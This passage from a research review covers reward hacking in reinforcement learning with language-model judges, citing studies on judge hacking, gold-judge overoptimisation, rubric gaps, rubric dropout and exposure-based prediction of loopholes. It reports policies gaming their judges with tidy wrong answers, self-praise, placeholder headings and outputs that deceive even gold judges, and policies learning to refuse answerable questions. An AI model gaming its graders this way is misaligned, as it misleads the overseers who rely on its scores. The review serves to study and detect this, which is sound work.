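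*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used verifiers that are much further apart. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel of models on 76% to 82% of rubric criteria, and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. With the weaker verifier, the policy's reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. A policy can exploit differences of this size, as policies did in the gold-judge experiments.

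Noise in training also lowers these correlations. If half of the variance between finished policies came from chance differences between training runs, even a perfect test would correlate with the results at only about 0.71. Repeating each run and averaging the results would reduce the noise but take several times as much compute. Studies also need more judges, because with fewer than about sixteen, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 includes zero. To tell whether reasons matter apart from accuracy, a study would need some judges from the policy's own family with high accuracy and low fidelity, because otherwise lineage could explain a collapse like RRM-32B's.

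## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a judge

Correlation studies compare finished policies, so they can't show when or why a judge stopped giving useful rewards. To find out, researchers follow one judge through a training run and repeatedly check its verdicts against a better standard.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems with known answers. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the answer key, and the reward was its confidence that the answer was correct. At the start, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted about 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Between steps 101 and 150, it accepted 86% of them. The judge and its pass mark stayed the same throughout, while the policy's score on held-out problems fell from 33% to 25%.

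### How training changes an error rate

The rise from 27% to 86% happened because training changed the mix of answers, which also explains the spreading trick in the section on human preferences. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of solutions with an obvious error and 90% of solutions that are tidy apart from one slip. If 20% of the wrong answers are tidy, the judge accepts 26% of them. If training raises the tidy share to 95%, it accepts 86%. These numbers are invented, but they roughly reproduce the rise Wang measured. A larger test set drawn from the starting policy would measure the 26% more precisely but would not predict the 86%.

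In one real case, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

None of the twelve combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when rewarded from the answer key instead, so the judge was limiting its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the answer key, which is too little to distinguish from zero, so the short training run may explain its failure to improve more than the judge does.

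Testing the judges beforehand was still somewhat useful. Wang measured how often each judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one at the start of training. Judges that did better on this test were fooled less deeply later, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The 95% interval, −0.94 to −0.14, is probably too narrow because the combinations share judges and policies. But two judges with starting scores of 0.844 and 0.842 ended up accepting 86% and 76% of the same policy's wrong answers.

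### The gold judge

Most prompts that need a judge have no answer key, so experimenters measure against a gold judge instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge, because human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimised a policy against each model. As optimisation continued, the gold model's scores for these policies rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

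They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the answers the policy now writes. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning follows

R = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the smaller model's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, where the gold score is βd. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the whole gain has gone by the time d reaches 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it out to d = 4.5. In the experiments, α was about the same for reward models of every size, and the larger ones had a smaller β.

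A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't improve this trade-off. Like stopping training early, it left the policy at an earlier point on the same curve.

Gao and colleagues also suggested that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how they reached that loss. They found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 selection. If this held for judges in reinforcement learning, a developer could choose a judge from its test score alone.

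### Agreement beside outcome

Liu and colleagues used the same design for language-model judges. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores, then used the trained judges to reward three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, which cost more to run and stopped at 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

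r = (81 − (predicted score − gold score)²) / 81

A score that is off by three points still earns 72/81, or 0.89, while an invalid score earns −1. This second stage helped mainly by teaching the judges to produce well-formed outputs. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped.

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers. They then trained the policies and had the gold judge score them on 1,000 new prompts.

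| Judge | Agreement (alpha) | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by RL only | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL only | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, then RL | 0.859 | High and rising scores |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, then RL | 0.893 | High and rising scores |

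Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to hacking, even though its rubrics came from the gold judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The fourth and fifth rows give the cleanest evidence that judges with nearly equal agreement can differ in robustness. Both judges write out their reasoning, and their agreement differs by 0.001, yet training against them had opposite results.

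All the answers in the agreement test came from a pool of existing models, and none from a policy trained against the judge.

Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the hacking and let the gold score peak higher, but every policy trained with one had hacked its reward by the end. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the hacking. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slowed the decline in gold score but didn't stop it.

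The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on short, medium and long reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement rose from 0.799 to 0.860 and 0.893. The short-reasoning judge led to the worst hacking, and the medium one trained better policies that still fell short of those trained with the long one. (The published agreement for the medium judge is identical to that of the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by RL only, 85.99 on a hundred-point scale, which may be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

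Taken at face value, these results are a strong argument for reasoning judges that imitate a better judge.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the high ratings came from outputs that deceived both the gold judge and a public benchmark's judge.

On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower. Changes to the gold judge's instructions, some aimed specifically at these outputs, didn't correct its ratings.

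Developers often train a policy with a cheap judge, then check for improvement by having a stronger judge compare it with the old version. A higher score from the stronger judge doesn't prove that the answers improved, because the policy may have found errors that both judges make. A lower score is still informative, because it means the two judges disagree about the new answers, and the weaker judge is more likely to be wrong.

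The second explanation is especially likely in this experiment. The smaller judges learned from the gold judge's scores, and the most successful ones also learned from its reasoning. A closer copy of a judge reproduces more of its errors, and a policy that exploits those errors will score well with the original. The experiment still shows that agreement on a fixed test didn't determine how the gold judge rated the trained policies. It doesn't show that people would prefer the policies trained with reasoning judges, and they clearly wouldn't prefer the deceptive outputs.

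The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, was less independent than it looks, because OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Arena-Hard-V2 also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more stable. It is therefore unclear whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake. Using judges from several companies doesn't fully solve the problem, since the panel of three model families passed 55% of wrong maths answers.

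*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a shared error in the opposite direction, in which judges underrate a certain kind of correct answer. The policy then learns to refuse questions that call for such answers, even when it could answer correctly, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't remove the error. The paper also reports that a policy that exploits a judge's tendency to overrate a certain form of answer keeps doing so beyond the training questions, while exploitation of a mistake about one particular answer doesn't spread.

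A check that involves no judge can expose damage that a judge misses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a judge by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts with and without this bonus:

| Policy | Arena-Hard (judged by a model) | IFBench (verifiable instructions) |
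|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3 | 31.7 |
| Trained without the bonus | 8.5 | 33.3 |
| Trained with the bonus | 10.5 | 23.7 |

A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have kept the policy that had lost a quarter of its ability to follow instructions. The reported amount of hacking also depends on how it is checked. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the measured exploitation rate on the same 45 answers ranged from 33% to 76% when only the verifier's configuration changed.

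### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

Training against a rubric can go wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two failures.

To isolate the judge's errors, the researchers had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit:

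exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. This estimate is cautious because only unanimous rejections count.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
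| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

So nearly two thirds of the policy's apparent new successes late in the medical run with the weaker judge were false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the main 7-billion-parameter one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

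The judges' mistakes fall into three groups. They passed answers that met only part of a compound criterion (36%), credited something the answer never stated (35%), or accepted a loosely related point in place of the specific one (29%). In the burn example, a judge might mark "says when to see a doctor and why" as met when the answer gives no reason. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

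Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also tried a signal computed from the policy. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being prompted with it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The reward from GPT-4o-mini did not reveal this peak, since it was still at or near its highest at the end of training.

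A better judge can't fix a gap in the rubric. On the medical questions, with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained one for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

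One possible reason is the way the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the gain adds about 13 points of reward out of 100 and the loss subtracts less than 0.2. The burn rubric has the same weakness. An answer that covers cool water, ice and when to see a doctor, and doesn't mention butter, gets full marks even if it adds three paragraphs of advice that is partly false.

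No people compared these answers. The judges that worked without rubrics were also language models, but their verdict is still fairly convincing because such judges often favour longer answers and here they preferred the shorter ones. The link between the rubrics' weights and the loss of quality is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

### Rubric dropout

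A fixed rubric also gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried changing that target. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other sources.

With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's scores from the gold judge and GPT-4o-mini rose together until about step 240. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had merely been lenient, the gap between the two scores would have stayed constant. On science questions, the gold score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Many late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied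 criteria about structure.

Rubric dropout removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. The judge scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

The same is true of honest improvements, so the argument for dropout depends on noise. Suppose answer X is 4 points above its group's average because of a single criterion, and answer Y is 4 points above because of four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a chance f = 50% of being removed, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. The variance of the lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared contributions, which is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for X (a standard deviation of 2 points) and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for Y (a standard deviation of 1 point). Broad improvements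 therefore give the policy a steadier signal than narrow ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. This noise should slow the learning of a trick more than prevent it.

That fits the results for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak gold score | Medical, late gold score | Science, peak gold score | Science, late gold score |
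|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it, and it hardly changed the peak. A developer who can occasionally run a gold judge would gain more by stopping at the peak, because ordinary science training scored 67.5% there, compared with 57.4% late in the run with dropout. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. Removing 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than removing none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left.

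Most of these figures come from single runs. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria removed. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Chance differences between runs could account for all the medical gains. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at 8 billion parameters are larger than the 3.1-point gap between the two medical runs, but nobody has repeated the science runs.

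A rubric often states one requirement several times in different words, so removing one version leaves the others in place. If each of three versions has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together. This beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from the setting with repeated runs, where comparing the first runs instead of the second would have shown a loss of 1.1 points.

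### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Developers would rather find a judge's dangerous flaws before training than learn of them when a gold score falls, but any judge has many flaws, and a policy may never exploit most of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested eight combinations of bias and dataset, and the policy exploited six, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started sooner when, early in training, answers with the rewarded feature also tended to be good. Across the six cases, the rank correlation between the strength of that link and the starting step is −0.83.

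Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure that a developer can calculate in advance. A flawed pattern of answer can spread only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern) × (share of such answers that the judge accepts)

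This is the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect in each step at the start. Two of their runs show why both rates matter. The judge was the same in both, each step had 256 answers, and A, B and C stand for three patterns of worthless answer:

| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
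| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Evaluators would have wrongly picked B in the first run if they had audited only the judge, and C in the second if they had audited only the policy.

The main experiment had 36 runs and used seven judges, which checked the policy's answers to maths problems against reference answers. In 12 of the runs, the policy exploited a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only 2.

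Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974, the judge's acceptance rate 0.937 and the judge's ordinary accuracy 0.379. Accuracy did worse than guessing partly because it is a single number for each judge, so it can't distinguish between patterns. It also ranked one pair of judges in the wrong order. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that judge was trained from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three. The acceptance rate's high score means auditing the judge alone reveals most of the dangerous patterns. Exposure adds the most when a developer wants to know which of those patterns will appear first.

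In the simplified theory of Shang and colleagues, an answer's logit grows at p × (r − V), where V is the average reward. Exposure is close to this rule but leaves out V, and the omission matters on easy problems. The judge already accepts most of the policy's answers there, so one more accepted answer gets little advantage. In a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.62 if two are accepted and 0.54 if six are (using the sample standard deviation). All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group. A version of the score that subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation did slightly better than exposure, at 0.993.

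Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In six of them, including the two in the table, exposure correctly predicted the first pattern the policy exploited. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next one in three. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern. Repairing a judge's flaws one at a time may therefore achieve little if several have high exposure.

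The method predicts which pattern the policy will exploit first, but not what happens afterwards. Once one pattern fills most of a group, another that the judge accepts even more often can overtake it. This happened in three of the six two-pattern runs, even though the second pattern had low exposure at the start.

An audit needs only about 4,000 samples from the policy, or 5% of the answers in one training run. The evidence for it comes from an artificial setting. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and produced the flawed patterns on its own in just 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training data. Control runs without the planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A developer can also calculate exposure only for patterns that somebody has already listed. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the policies that deceived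 the gold judge improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, when their scores rose sharply. An audit of the starting policy might not have detected what they later learned.
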